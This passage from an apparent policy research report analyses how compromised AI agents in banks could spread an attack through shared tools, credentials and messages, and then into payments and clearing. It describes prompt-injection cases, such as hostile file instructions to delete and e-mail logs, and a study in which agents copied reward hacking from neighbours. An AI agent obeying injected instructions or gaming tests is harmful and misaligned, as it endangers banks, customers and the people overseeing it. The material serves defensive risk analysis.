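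Takashita also asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it could use in one session. It listed 143, of which 43 (30%) were visible at the start. The agent could load the other 100 by running a search, and it decided when to search.

A snapshot at the start would therefore have missed most of the tools but no kind of effect. The agent sorted the tools by effect into ten kinds, such as reaching the network, changing an outside service or starting another agent, and the 43 visible tools already covered all ten. One of the 43 was a shell, which runs any command on the machine. When Takashita removed every other tool for a given effect, the shell could still produce five of the ten effects.

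The other five effects, such as sending messages or publishing something, needed an identity that the shell did not have. The missing credential blocked them, and the list of forbidden tools made no difference. For a bank, this suggests counting what an agent's credentials allow before counting its tools. The evidence comes from one session with one agent, which classified the tools from their descriptions and could not see permission checks on individual calls.

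### Declared maps and labels

Takashita's map works only for code that the bank can read, and a connector to a vendor's server usually comes with only a description. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that MCP require each tool to carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Software outside the agent would check the labels before each call and could, for example, stop private data from going to a tool that writes to an outside system.

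The idea was tested on a formal model of a calendar agent with three tools, one of which sends e-mail. An analysis program tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that leaked private details into an e-mail. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The system had not yet been built around a real agent.

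The method depends on accurate labels. Doshi and colleagues would trust the labels on a company's own tools, and suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or certified labels for the rest. In the six-agent example, a correct label on the gateway connector lets the bank block it, and the records agent's reach stays at 3. If the connector is wrongly labeled read-only, the bank may let it through and keep recording a reach of 3 when the true reach is 13.

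### Hashes of approved tools

A tool's owner can also change it after the bank has approved it, and might add a hostile instruction to the description or a new input that exposes more data. Acharya and Gupta propose a fingerprint check. When someone approves a tool, the system calculates a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the tool's definition does. Before each call, it recalculates the hash and blocks the call if the two differ. They prove that this always detects a changed definition, with computation that grows in proportion to the number of calls and tools.

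The proof assumes that the approved definition was safe and that the hash function is sound. It covers only the definition, so if the owner changes the program behind the tool but not the definition, the hash still matches. Acharya and Gupta list this as an open problem. They have not built or tested their framework. They estimate from figures for similar components that all its checks together would add 4 to 9 milliseconds per call.

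Hashes also help the measurement. If the system refuses any tool without an approved hash, an agent's list of tools can grow only when someone approves an addition. The bank can then redraw the graph and find the records agent's reach of 13 before the connector is in use. This would not cover a shell, which an agent can use to reach something new without adding a tool.

### Authorization of each new step

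Other systems check each action as the agent takes it. In *AgentCap* (2026), a gateway outside the model verifies a specific permission before forwarding a tool call. The permission belongs to one session and one line of delegation, so an agent in an unrelated session can't reuse it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes PORTICO, which issues temporary tokens and cancels each one as soon as its subtask ends, so that authority doesn't linger.

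Even when each call is checked separately, harmless steps can add up to a forbidden one. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send customer traffic to the selected version, but it may not send traffic to a version that has not been reviewed. A checker that keeps no record of earlier actions receives the same final request whether or not the review took place, so it has to allow the request in both cases or block it in both.

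In one system, a person approves a structured contract for the whole task that sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the resources the agent may use, its obligations and the forbidden outcomes. Whenever the agent adds a subgoal, changes its plan or delegates work, it must supply evidence that the new plan stays within the contract. The system checks this evidence, then checks again before each action takes effect. A change in policy or in the relevant facts cancels earlier approvals.

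The agent's actions provably cannot lead to a forbidden outcome if one person has authority over the whole task, every action that matters passes through the checker, and the checker accurately describes each action's effects. An exact check also requires a finite number of possible actions and states. The system cannot tell whether the contract itself was a good idea.

The test used 96 cases in matched pairs. In 48 the agent stayed within its task, and in the other 48 its plan drifted outside it. The full system completed every case in which the agent stayed within its task and reached no forbidden state in the drifted cases. A simple list of permitted actions allowed a forbidden state in 33 of the 48 drifted cases. Zhu and Wang constructed the cases, basing half of them on tasks in public benchmarks, and the test used no language model. It therefore shows that the checker follows its rules,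 but not how well real agents would work with it.

A contract that covers only customer records would keep the records agent's reach at 3, no matter how many connectors the agent found. The assumptions are harder to meet in a bank than in the test. Code with its own network access could bypass the checker. Payments often involve several departments or firms, but the system rejects any task with more than one source of authority. It also blocks plans that exceed its size limits, such as the limit of 64 subgoals, which is safe but could stop legitimate work.

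### Reachability over a few facts

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, calculate the probability that an agent ever reaches a harmful state. They reduce the agent's long record of messages and tool calls to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has write access" or "has confirmation". For each combination of facts, a filter lists the types of tool call the agent may make. Every list includes stopping and calling a person.

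The calculation then assumes the worst about the agent. With k steps left, the risk in state s is

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. At each step the formula picks the permitted action with the greatest chance of eventual harm. Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the most dangerous values consistent with the data. If the result is above the bank's limit, the method forbids more actions until the result is within the limit.

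The result's main assumptions are that the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next, that harm is permanent, that the agent can always stop safely, and that the system responds the same way whichever model is acting. It also requires a list of every possible outcome of each action. Analysts can use the logs to detect that the chosen facts are inadequate, but not to prove that they are sufficient.

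On a small grid where the true risk was known, that risk stayed below the calculated bound in all 100 sets of simulated logs at each of two sample sizes. The bound was conservative, at 0.072 in one run where the true worst case was 0.009. A second test used a simulated file system with small language models, and some files contained instructions to delete production logs and e-mail them out. Without the filter, one model caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With the filter, none of the seven controllers, one of them a script, caused harm in a total of 1,050 runs. Even with the filter, the weakest model never completed the task in one setting.

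The harmful actions did not appear in the logs. A simpler method that treated unseen events as impossible calculated a risk of zero and failed against a hostile agent every time. Baheri and Wei assume that an unseen action could lead to any of its listed outcomes, so their filter blocked the harmful actions.

The bound still holds if the bank replaces the language model, as banks will do often, but not if the agent's tools or permissions change. The method starts from a fixed catalogue of actions, so if the records agent gained a connector to the settlement gateway, the bank would have to add the new action and its possible outcomes to the catalogue and recalculate the bound before letting the agent use the connector.

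## When does a local compromise become fleet-wide?

An attack graph lists the agents an intruder could reach from a compromised one. It doesn't predict how many the intruder would compromise, because some attempts fail and each success gives the intruder another agent to attack from. Nagaraj and Lee apply an epidemiological method for this kind of spread to a fleet, their term for a population of agents that share a model or can affect one another.

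Nagaraj and Lee published their monograph in August 2026. The two Federal Reserve economists write in a personal capacity and call the work preliminary. It is mostly theorems, which they check by simulating the same equations. The close match therefore confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents, and the numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee also discuss a corrupted settlement agent and argue for prevention over detection, but their contagion model does not depend on either.

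### The branching ratio

Suppose each agent is linked to c others on average, for example through shared tools or credentials, and a compromise spreads along each link with probability q. One compromised agent then compromises an average of c × q others, a number called the branching ratio.

If the ratio is below 1, the spread dies out. At 0.8, the first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise 0.64 more, and the total comes to five agents, including the first. That total is about the same in a fleet of 500 as in one of 50,000.

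Above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last until the intruder starts running out of uncompromised agents. The share S of the fleet that a large outbreak takes is the solution of

S = 1 − exp(−c × q × S)

An agent escapes only if no compromised agent passes the compromise to it. If a share S of the fleet ends up compromised, an agent has on average c × q × S links that would have carried the compromise to it. In a large random network, the chance that it has no such links is exp(−c × q × S). This chance must equal 1 − S, the share of agents that escape.

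The table shows results for agents with four links on average. Nagaraj and Lee take the method from *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, a physics paper that treats an outbreak as the set of points still connected after each link independently works or fails.

| Chance per link (q) | Branching ratio | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak | Share with four isolated segments |
|---|---|---|---|
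| 0.2 | 0.8 | No large outbreak | No large outbreak |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | No large outbreak | No large outbreak |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Even at a ratio of 1.6, some compromises die out in the first few steps. One that starts at a random agent has a 64% chance of becoming large, and a large one reaches about 64% of the fleet, so the average outbreak reaches about 41%. Almost no outbreak is close to that average, because most either stop after a few agents or become large. An attacker who knows which agents are well connected can start there and cause a large outbreak every time.

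A bank might lower the success rate q from 0.4 to 0.2 by running its agents on different models, because an exploit written for one model often fails on another. This prevents large outbreaks in the example, but an attacker who raises q to just 0.25 brings the ratio back up to 1.

### What segments do

Segmentation divides the fleet into groups and prevents a compromise from spreading between them. With four equal segments, an outbreak that starts at one agent still compromises about 64% of the agents in its segment, but this is only about 16% of the fleet.

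This cap assumes that each agent still has four links, all inside its segment. If the bank instead cuts the links between segments without replacing them, each agent keeps about one link, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.4, and the outbreak dies out. A bank that gives each department its own tool server but lets agents share it as freely as before is closer to the first case, which gives weaker protection.

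### Adding the persuasion links

The links so far are technical ones. Nagaraj and Lee's second graph, described earlier, covers the requests that one agent persuades another to accept. If each agent can send text to c′ others and each recipient accepts with probability p, the branching ratio becomes

c × q + c′ × p

Suppose the technical links give a safe ratio of 0.8. If each agent can also message five others and recipients accept one request in ten, the persuasion links add 0.5. The ratio rises to 1.3, and a large outbreak compromises about 42% of the fleet, even though a bank that tested only the technical links would have judged it safe.

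Adding the two numbers is valid only if an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then pass on the technical compromise too. If it can only repeat the request, the ratio that matters is the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, and no large outbreak occurs. Nagaraj and Lee think their assumption usually holds where agents share a workspace, since the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read. With these numbers, the ratio exceeds 1 if the assumption holds for more than a quarter of the persuaded agents.

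*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar example, also with invented numbers, in which a fleet has well-connected agents and more isolated ones. On average, each well-connected agent compromises 0.75 others of its own kind and each isolated agent 0.45, so neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But each group also compromises members of the other, which raises the combined ratio to 1.092, enough to sustain an outbreak across the fleet.

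Once c′ × p exceeds 1, segmenting only the technical links can shrink a large outbreak but cannot prevent one. With five message links per agent, that happens when recipients accept more than one request in five. At an acceptance rate of 0.3, the persuasion links alone have a ratio of 1.5. If the technical links add 0.8, as above, removing all of them would cut a large outbreak from about 86% of the fleet to 58%.

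When c′ × p is below 1, the effect of segmentation depends on whether it removes links. In the example with a ratio of 1.3, four technical segments would leave the 42% unchanged if each agent kept four technical links inside its segment, because messages would carry the compromise between segments. If the bank cut the links between segments without replacing them, the ratio would fall to 0.7.

### Evidence from networks of agents

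The best measurement of behaviour passing between current agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which studied cheating on programming tasks. Vaid gave agents a problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

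Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Nobody had asked them to cheat or told them it was acceptable. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The acceptance rate varied widely between models. In smaller teams, agents saw a record that listed a teammate's cheat as accepted. One such entry raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. A bank therefore cannot apply a single value of p from this experiment to a fleet that runs on several models.

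The results also fit poorly with the assumption that each link works independently. For gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58%. If each cheat had a separate chance of persuading the agent, three should have raised it to about 89%, but the actual figure was 68%. Some agents seem to resist however often they see the example, and for them the formula overstates the spread.

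Copying a teammate's code is also very different from releasing a payment or using a stolen credential. Vaid's experiment shows that networked agents can pick up forbidden behaviour from one another, but it provides little evidence of how often a bank's agents would.

### One fault that hits every agent

A fleet can also fail without anything spreading between agents, when one event hits them all at once. Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance of receiving a faulty update in a given period, and that update would cost 100 per agent. The expected loss for that period is 1 per agent.

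Nagaraj and Lee measure the tail loss, here the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Out of 1,000 periods, the worst 25 would on average include the 10 with the faulty update, each with a loss of 100, and 15 with no loss, so the tail loss is 40. This figure does not depend on the number of agents, so a larger fleet does not reduce it.

The result is very different if agents fail independently, each with the same 1% chance and loss of 100. The table gives the tail loss per agent in both cases.

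| Number of agents | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 40 |

If agents fail independently, a large fleet has a few failures in most periods and rarely many more, so the tail loss falls towards the expected loss of 1. A bank that measured one agent's failure rate and assumed independence would calculate a tail loss of 1.2 for 10,000 agents when the true figure was 40.

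The 1% chance would also probably not stay fixed if someone could cause the fault on purpose, because an attacker gains more from compromising a model that more agents depend on. If the chance rose to 2%, the tail loss would double to 80. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an attacker who mainly wants to do damage prefers to target the shared model once about five agents depend on it, while one who wants money and fears being caught prefers it only above about 36 agents.

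Running agents on different models removes this shared fault, but agents may still fail together if they imitate one another. If each agent's losses include half of its peers' average loss, every loss in the example doubles, and so does the tail loss. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with no shared model can have a tail loss that diversification doesn't remove, if they defer to one another more under stress.

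No experiment has tested whether agents do that. The Hansen and Lee experiment with trading agents suggests that, in ordinary conditions, agents follow the crowd less than people do. Its agents acted on their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. Instructions to maximise profit made the agents follow others somewhat more, so a bank's prompts could change the result.

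### Agents on one credential

The contagion model places links at random, so two agents that link to a third rarely link to each other. But agents that share a credential are all linked to each other. According to *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, the number that must stay below 1 is q × (n − 1) for a group of n such agents. With q at 0.2, that number is 1 for a group of six and 4 for a group of 21.

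A channel that every agent reads works the same way. In one simulated stock market, each forum post reaches all the other agents. Wang and Saxena calculate that even the most resistant model they considered passes the threshold on this forum once there are more than ten agents.

A shared credential may also make the links succeed or fail together, like the three routes to the ledger in the earlier example. In that case, the useful measure is the number of further groups that a compromised group leads to.

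*Epidemics on random intersection graphs* (2010) gives a separate epidemic threshold for networks made of overlapping groups. Suppose every group has ten agents, and a compromise of one always spreads to the other nine. The outbreak can keep spreading between groups if, on average, more than one of those nine also belongs to a second group. A bank could check this from its list of credentials without estimating q for every pair of agents.

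Overlapping groups can also slow an outbreak, because compromised agents that all link to one another often target agents that are already compromised. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 26% in networks with tightly knit neighbourhoods and 34% in randomly linked ones, though there were too few networks to be confident of the difference.

### Hubs

Real identity networks also have hubs, systems with far more links than average. *Hopper* (2021), a study of logins at the file-storage company Dropbox, found servers that each received logins from more than 100 machines, including those that check everyone's identity.

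A few hubs can raise the branching ratio far above what the average number of links suggests. Suppose 99 agents in 100 have three links each, and the hundredth has 100. The average is about four, so with q at 0.2 the simple formula gives a ratio of 0.8 and no large outbreak. But a compromise is much more likely to reach the hub than any other agent, because the hub has more links. An agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has about 26 further links on average. The true ratio is therefore about 5.3, and the equations in *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks* give a large outbreak that reaches about a fifth of the fleet.

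The most uneven networks have no threshold above zero, according to *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of the field. A bank's fleet is too small for that to hold exactly, but its safe value of q could be very low.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides some evidence of the same pattern among AI agents. In its simulations, hostile content spread through items that some agents wrote and others read. The three largest spreaders directly compromised 19, 16 and 12 agents, and each was the most-read agent in its run.

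However, hubs don't always spread a compromise, because the direction of their links matters. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) mapped which systems on a real Windows network held credentials that opened others. The 3,389 systems had 2.6 outgoing links on average. Assuming that credential theft always succeeded, an intruder could reach only about three others from an average system, whereas the random-network formula would predict a large outbreak of about 90% of the systems. Two hubs accepted logins from 1,853 systems each, but gave an intruder little access to other systems.

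Powell then added the credentials that administrators had left behind on systems they had recently logged in to. Only about 10% of systems held such credentials, but including them raised the number of links from 8,747 to 547,334. Powell warns that these numbers apply to that one network, but they show how much an average can miss. A tool server is a more dangerous kind of hub than the two in Powell's first map, because agents connect to it and also read what it sends back.

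### Attackers who start in several places

The cap of 0.16 from four segments applies to an outbreak that starts at one agent. An attacker who gets into two segments can compromise 0.32 of the fleet, and one who gets into all four can compromise the full 0.64. Assuming a single starting point is reasonable for an accident, such as one agent running a corrupted script, but not for hostile documents, which an attacker can send to every department with little extra effort.

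Segments still make the attack harder if the attacker needs a separate way into each. Nagaraj and Lee therefore stress that segments need their own credentials, identity systems and suppliers. If all four segments accept tokens from one issuer, as in the case that Taipale and Lainio modelled, an attacker who compromises the issuer gets into all four at once.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

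No bank has published values of c, q, c′ or p for its agents. Rough guesses are of limited use because the outcome changes sharply near a ratio of 1. With four links, raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 expands the compromise from about five agents to almost a third of the fleet.

Testing one agent would not provide the missing number. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have to estimate the ratio for each deployment, because repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and controls on agents' actions can all shift the threshold. The ratio also depends on how quickly the bank isolates a compromised agent. If the agent compromises two others an hour, the ratio is 2 when isolation takes an hour and 0.5 when it takes 15 minutes. The formula for S has no time term, so q has to account for this effect.

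The formula describes very large fleets, and Nagaraj and Lee tested it on 4,000 simulated agents. A fleet the size of BNY's 134 digital employees has no sharp threshold, and by chance, a compromise could spread to a substantial part of it even at a ratio slightly below 1.

Past incidents would be of limited help in estimating how likely a fleet-wide compromise is. Nagaraj and Lee note that an entire incident history may contain one fleet-wide event or none. Most recorded attacks also come from criminals who want money, and they may avoid the shared model because attacking it draws more attention. If so, the record would be a poor guide to attackers who want to cause disruption.

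A fleet-wide failure might not reveal its cause, because a fault in a shared model, a compromise that spread, and agents that imitated one another could all produce the same total number of failures. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents may message one another. The change in total failures would show how much of the problem spreads through messages. A bank could do this in a test environment, using planted instructions instead of a real intruder.

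## How would the damage reach payments, clearing and other banks?

A bank with compromised agents pays the usual costs of a breach, such as investigations and customer compensation. The damage reaches other banks mainly through payments that fail to arrive, go to the wrong recipient or leave both sides unsure of what they owe.

### From one bank's systems to its counterparties

Large US banks pay one another mostly through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system that transfers reserves, the money banks hold in accounts at the Fed. Banks use some of the money they receive during the day to make their own payments.

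Suppose the document agent in the earlier example follows hostile instructions and reaches the settlement gateway through the tool server it shares with the gateway agent. The bank may then be unable to send payments, either because the intruder disables the gateway or because the bank closes it to keep the intruder from sending money out. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) describes how Finastra, a payment services provider, disconnected its servers during an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020, which left some of its customers without access to payments.

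The stricken bank's counterparties may keep paying it even though it can't pay them. Suppose another bank starts the day with $10 billion in reserves and expects to send the stricken bank $5 billion and receive $6 billion. If it sends its payments but receives nothing, it ends the day with $5 billion instead of $11 billion. To protect itself, it may hold back payments to a third bank that has no connection with the stricken one.

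An intruder who wants money would keep the gateway running and send false payments. In 2016, thieves used fraudulent SWIFT messages to take more than $100 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the New York Fed. Such payments are hard to undo because of settlement finality, which exists so that recipients can safely use the money at once. If senders could cancel payments hours later, any payments the recipient had since made would also be in doubt, as would those made by the banks it had paid. Stolen money is therefore harder to recover than money sent to another bank by mistake, which that bank would probably return.

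The bank may also be unable to tell which payments are genuine. If an intruder has had access to the payments queue for a week, staff have to check each waiting instruction against another record or hold them all. Counterparties have to decide whether to trust payments and messages they have already received from the bank, and some may disconnect from it until they know.

### Why false records take longer to repair than an outage

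In an outage, the records are usually sound, so the bank can restart its systems or switch to a second site. If an intruder has changed the records, the second site probably has the same false entries, because banks copy their data there continuously. An older backup may be clean, but it lacks the genuine transactions made since then, and staff have to add those back one by one.

Staff also need to know when the first false entry was made. Eisenbach and colleagues cite a 2020 IBM study in which financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, though they were faster than firms in other industries. Customers and other banks may have acted on the false balances in the meantime, and some of the resulting disputes would have to go to court.

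Shared credentials make it slower to find corrupted ledger entries. Suppose three agents changed 50,000 entries in a week, and the reconciliation agent, which changed 10,000 of them, turns out to be compromised. Staff can start with those 10,000 if each agent has its own login, but all 50,000 are suspect if the three agents share an account.

International standards ask clearing houses and other market infrastructures to be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of that day. The standards come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which is made up of central banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions. Their 2016 guidance on cyberattacks keeps the two-hour objective but asks operators to use judgment so that restarting does not make matters worse.

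Recovering within two hours is realistic after a power failure at a firm with a second site, but much less so when staff first have to find out which records are false. An operator might then have to either miss the two-hour objective or restart with records it can't verify.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that if nobody can review an irreversible action before it takes effect, monitoring does not change the chance that it eventually happens. Only measures that remove the agent's ability to take the action, or make it less likely to try, lower that chance. Their example is a corrupted settlement agent.

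The theorem's result depends heavily on payments becoming irreversible before monitoring can stop them. If the gateway holds each large payment for ten minutes while a second person approves it, monitoring can still stop it during that time. Detection also limits the damage from a series of smaller payments. If a corrupted agent sends 50 false instructions a minute and staff stop it after ten minutes, 500 payments are final, but the bank avoids the rest. The theorem fits best where a single instruction can do most of the harm, as some settlement instructions could.

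### Inside a clearing house

After two firms trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. It then nets each firm's trades, so that the firm pays or receives only the difference. If Bank A sells $100 million of Treasury bonds to Bank B, which sells them to Bank C for the same price, Bank B owes nothing after netting, and the clearing house passes Bank C's money to Bank A.

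Netting depends on the clearing house's record of who owes what. If nobody can trust that record, the banks may have to settle each trade separately, and Bank B may need to find $100 million to pay Bank A before Bank C pays it. DTCC's Fixed Income Clearing Corporation clears several trillion dollars of US Treasury trades on an ordinary day, and DTCC's subsidiaries together processed about $15 trillion per business day in 2024. Because of netting, much less money than this changes hands.

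False data could also distort margin, the collateral that members provide to cover losses if they default. The clearing house recalculates margin at least daily from members' positions and market prices. If an intruder inflates a price or position in the data, financially sound members may have to provide large sums within hours. A member would probably notice and dispute a margin demand that was much too high. It would have less reason to dispute one that was too low, and the clearing house would then hold too little collateral if that member defaulted. Surviving members usually share any loss that the defaulter's collateral and the clearing house's own funds don't cover.

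Settlement instructions raise the same problem as payments. If a false instruction delivers bonds to the wrong member, that member may have sold them or pledged them for a loan before anyone notices.

For now, an intruder would most likely reach these records at DTCC through the company's software-development agents. A member's failure can also disrupt the market without any fault at the clearing house. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the US operations of the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted its Treasury trades and its borrowing against Treasuries, and briefly affected the whole Treasury market, according to *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025).

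Participants also have few alternatives when a market infrastructure fails. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a hypothetical state-backed attack on payment, clearing and settlement systems at once, accompanied by a disinformation campaign, in which the operators' backup arrangements fail to absorb the shock. The board does not estimate how likely this scenario is.

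### One large bank stops paying for a day

Federal Reserve economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee produced the best-known estimate of how payment failures spread, using Fedwire payment records. They assumed that one bank could receive payments but not send any for a full day, and recalculated other banks' reserves without the payments it would have sent. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below its recent average.

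In simulated attacks on each of the five most active banks, an average of 6% of other institutions became impaired. These were often very large and held about 38% of the assets outside the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31% of the network.

When banks in the simulation could also protect themselves by holding back payments, only slightly more of the system was impaired, but the payments they withheld could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. If the attacked bank remained unable to pay, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

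Impairment here means a shortage of cash, so an impaired bank may still be solvent. The researchers also estimated that if the shortage became a loss, for example through disputed payments, it would equal at least 37% of core capital at the worst-hit 5% of affected banks.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing the date. Attacks on the worst seasonal days had about 11% more impact than attacks on a typical day, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. An intruder who can read a bank's payment records through a shared account might be able to identify such dates, although most would probably not wait for them.

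Smaller banks could also spread the damage. In the study, there was a group of US banks with under $10 billion in assets each whose combined failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions on 9% of days. With a limit of $50 billion, the figure was 40%. Small banks that buy their agents from the same supplier could form such a group.

The simulation does not estimate how likely an attack is or whether an agent would cause it. It also leaves out emergency action by the attacked bank, which might be able to send some payments by other means. Its starting assumption is a good fit for a bank that has closed its gateway, but a weaker fit for one with false records, because counterparties might then stop sending the bank money, which would reduce the drain on their reserves.

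### A shared supplier fails

Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated the failure of a single service provider, using regulators' lists of which banks use which providers. When the provider had several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. These banks might owe each other nothing and be connected only through the provider.

A real attack of this kind had much smaller effects. Kotidis and Schreft studied a multi-day cyberattack on a technology supplier. The supplier took its systems offline, and some of its bank clients could no longer send Fedwire payments in their usual way. Other banks received less money than expected and borrowed to cover the gap, which kept the disruption from spreading further. A single event cannot show that banks would always manage this, but it is the only one researchers have traced through the payment system in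 such detail.

Chang and colleagues estimated direct losses instead of missing payments. They used a commercial model from the cyber-risk company CyberCube to run 50,000 simulations of each scenario for the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest US nonbank financial firms. The model classifies about 200 of these firms' suppliers as single points of failure, meaning that an attack on one could cause losses at many firms. It puts about 55% of those suppliers in its high-risk group, compared with 27% of the banks.

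The study is best known for finding that catastrophic losses could be up to about 60 times larger than routine ones. For the banks, routine losses exceeded $3.5 billion in only one simulated year in 1,000. The catastrophic figure was $231 billion, about 66 times as much, but it adds together six separate scenarios, each at its own one-in-1,000 level. The largest scenario alone is about 24 times the routine figure.

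That scenario is a data theft at an e-commerce platform, which affects no more than four banks in any simulation. Destructive software at a cloud provider is closer to the systemic case. It affects up to 90 of the 100 banks, and at the one-in-1,000 level it costs them $43.5 billion, about 13 times the routine figure. Its median cost is $0.2 billion. The banks as a group could absorb even the $43.5 billion loss, which is about 5% of their annual revenue.

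These are direct costs, mostly from interrupted business. Chang and colleagues left out spillovers such as losses at counterparties, and they couldn't observe how well each firm would keep working during an attack. Their estimate and the Fedwire simulation therefore cover different parts of the damage. Nobody has combined the two for an attack through AI agents.

### Leytes's model of an AI vendor

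*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) comes closest to such a combination. Leytes, who works at NICE Actimize, simulated an attack on a company that supplies AI services such as fraud screening to banks. NICE Actimize sells software of this kind. The simulated system is entirely synthetic and has 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and banks, and 1,400 debts between banks.

Each day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of spreading the compromise to each vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. It can also impair the banks it serves, and is more likely to impair those that rely heavily on AI. Impaired banks pass losses to the banks they owe money to, and a bank fails if these losses use up too much of its capital. The table shows the average results of 150 runs.

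| Vendor attacked first | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Bank failures | Loss (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each vendor has a criticality score, and vendors with higher scores tend to serve more banks. The top group scores about 3.1 times as high as the middle group, but attacks on it cause losses about 8.3 times as large, so losses rise almost with the square of the score. Leytes attributes this to the very large banks, which critical vendors are more likely to serve and whose failure damages many other banks. A simultaneous attack on ten of the least critical vendors impaired about 27 banks but caused almost no loss.

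The pattern is more believable than the amounts. By the paper's own figures for assets and capital, the simulated banks have about $6.4 trillion of capital, so one attack on a top vendor destroys about a quarter of it on average. Much of this follows from the assumption that vendors compromise one another. With an average of 41 other vendors sharing a bank with each one, the branching ratio is

0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

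This is far above the threshold of 1, so an attack that starts at a well-connected vendor almost always spreads. Leytes doesn't derive the 10% chance from data, and vendors that share a customer may have no technical connection at all. An intruder could move between vendors by finding one's credentials in records held by another, as the Drift thieves tried to do, but there is no evidence that this would work 10% of the time.

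A supplier that holds many banks' agent credentials would resemble one of the critical vendors in Leytes's simulation, because a single compromise would reach all those banks without having to spread to other suppliers. The largest vendor in the simulation serves 194 of the 220 banks directly. The simulation doesn't include agents or credentials, and Leytes says none of its results is a forecast for a real institution.

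### What officials say about shared dependencies

Officials broadly agree that shared technology could turn one cyberattack into a problem for the whole financial system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are less worried about new kinds of attack than about the speed and scale of attacks. AI could help attackers find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many institutions almost simultaneously. Adrian and colleagues want stress tests to combine a long outage with its financial effects, including disrupted settlement, margin calls and forced sales of assets.

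Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, point out in *A Mythos moment?* that a firm that finds a flaw in shared code gets only part of the benefit, because every other user of the code also becomes safer. Firms may therefore do too little of this work. The BIS economists give this as a reason for authorities to coordinate it.

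The ESRB is concerned that supervisors may not see all the dependencies. EU rules require many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the register may miss suppliers further down the chain and common open-source components. The board also notes that firms need to know where they use AI, including in internal agents.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 and beyond. In August 2026 he warned G20 finance ministers that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, according to the FSB's summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He also asked firms to prepare for disruption that affects several of them at once or the technology they share, and to be able to rebuild critical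 systems from blank machines, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.

The IMF, ESRB and BIS publications and the FSB's summary of Bailey's letter do not discuss credentials shared by AI agents. They mainly cover attackers with powerful AI models, not the agents that banks run themselves. The IMF note comes closest, citing a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that most detected attacks used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes, as an intruder with a shared agent credential would. It also recommends strict access controls and designs that limit how far damage can spread.

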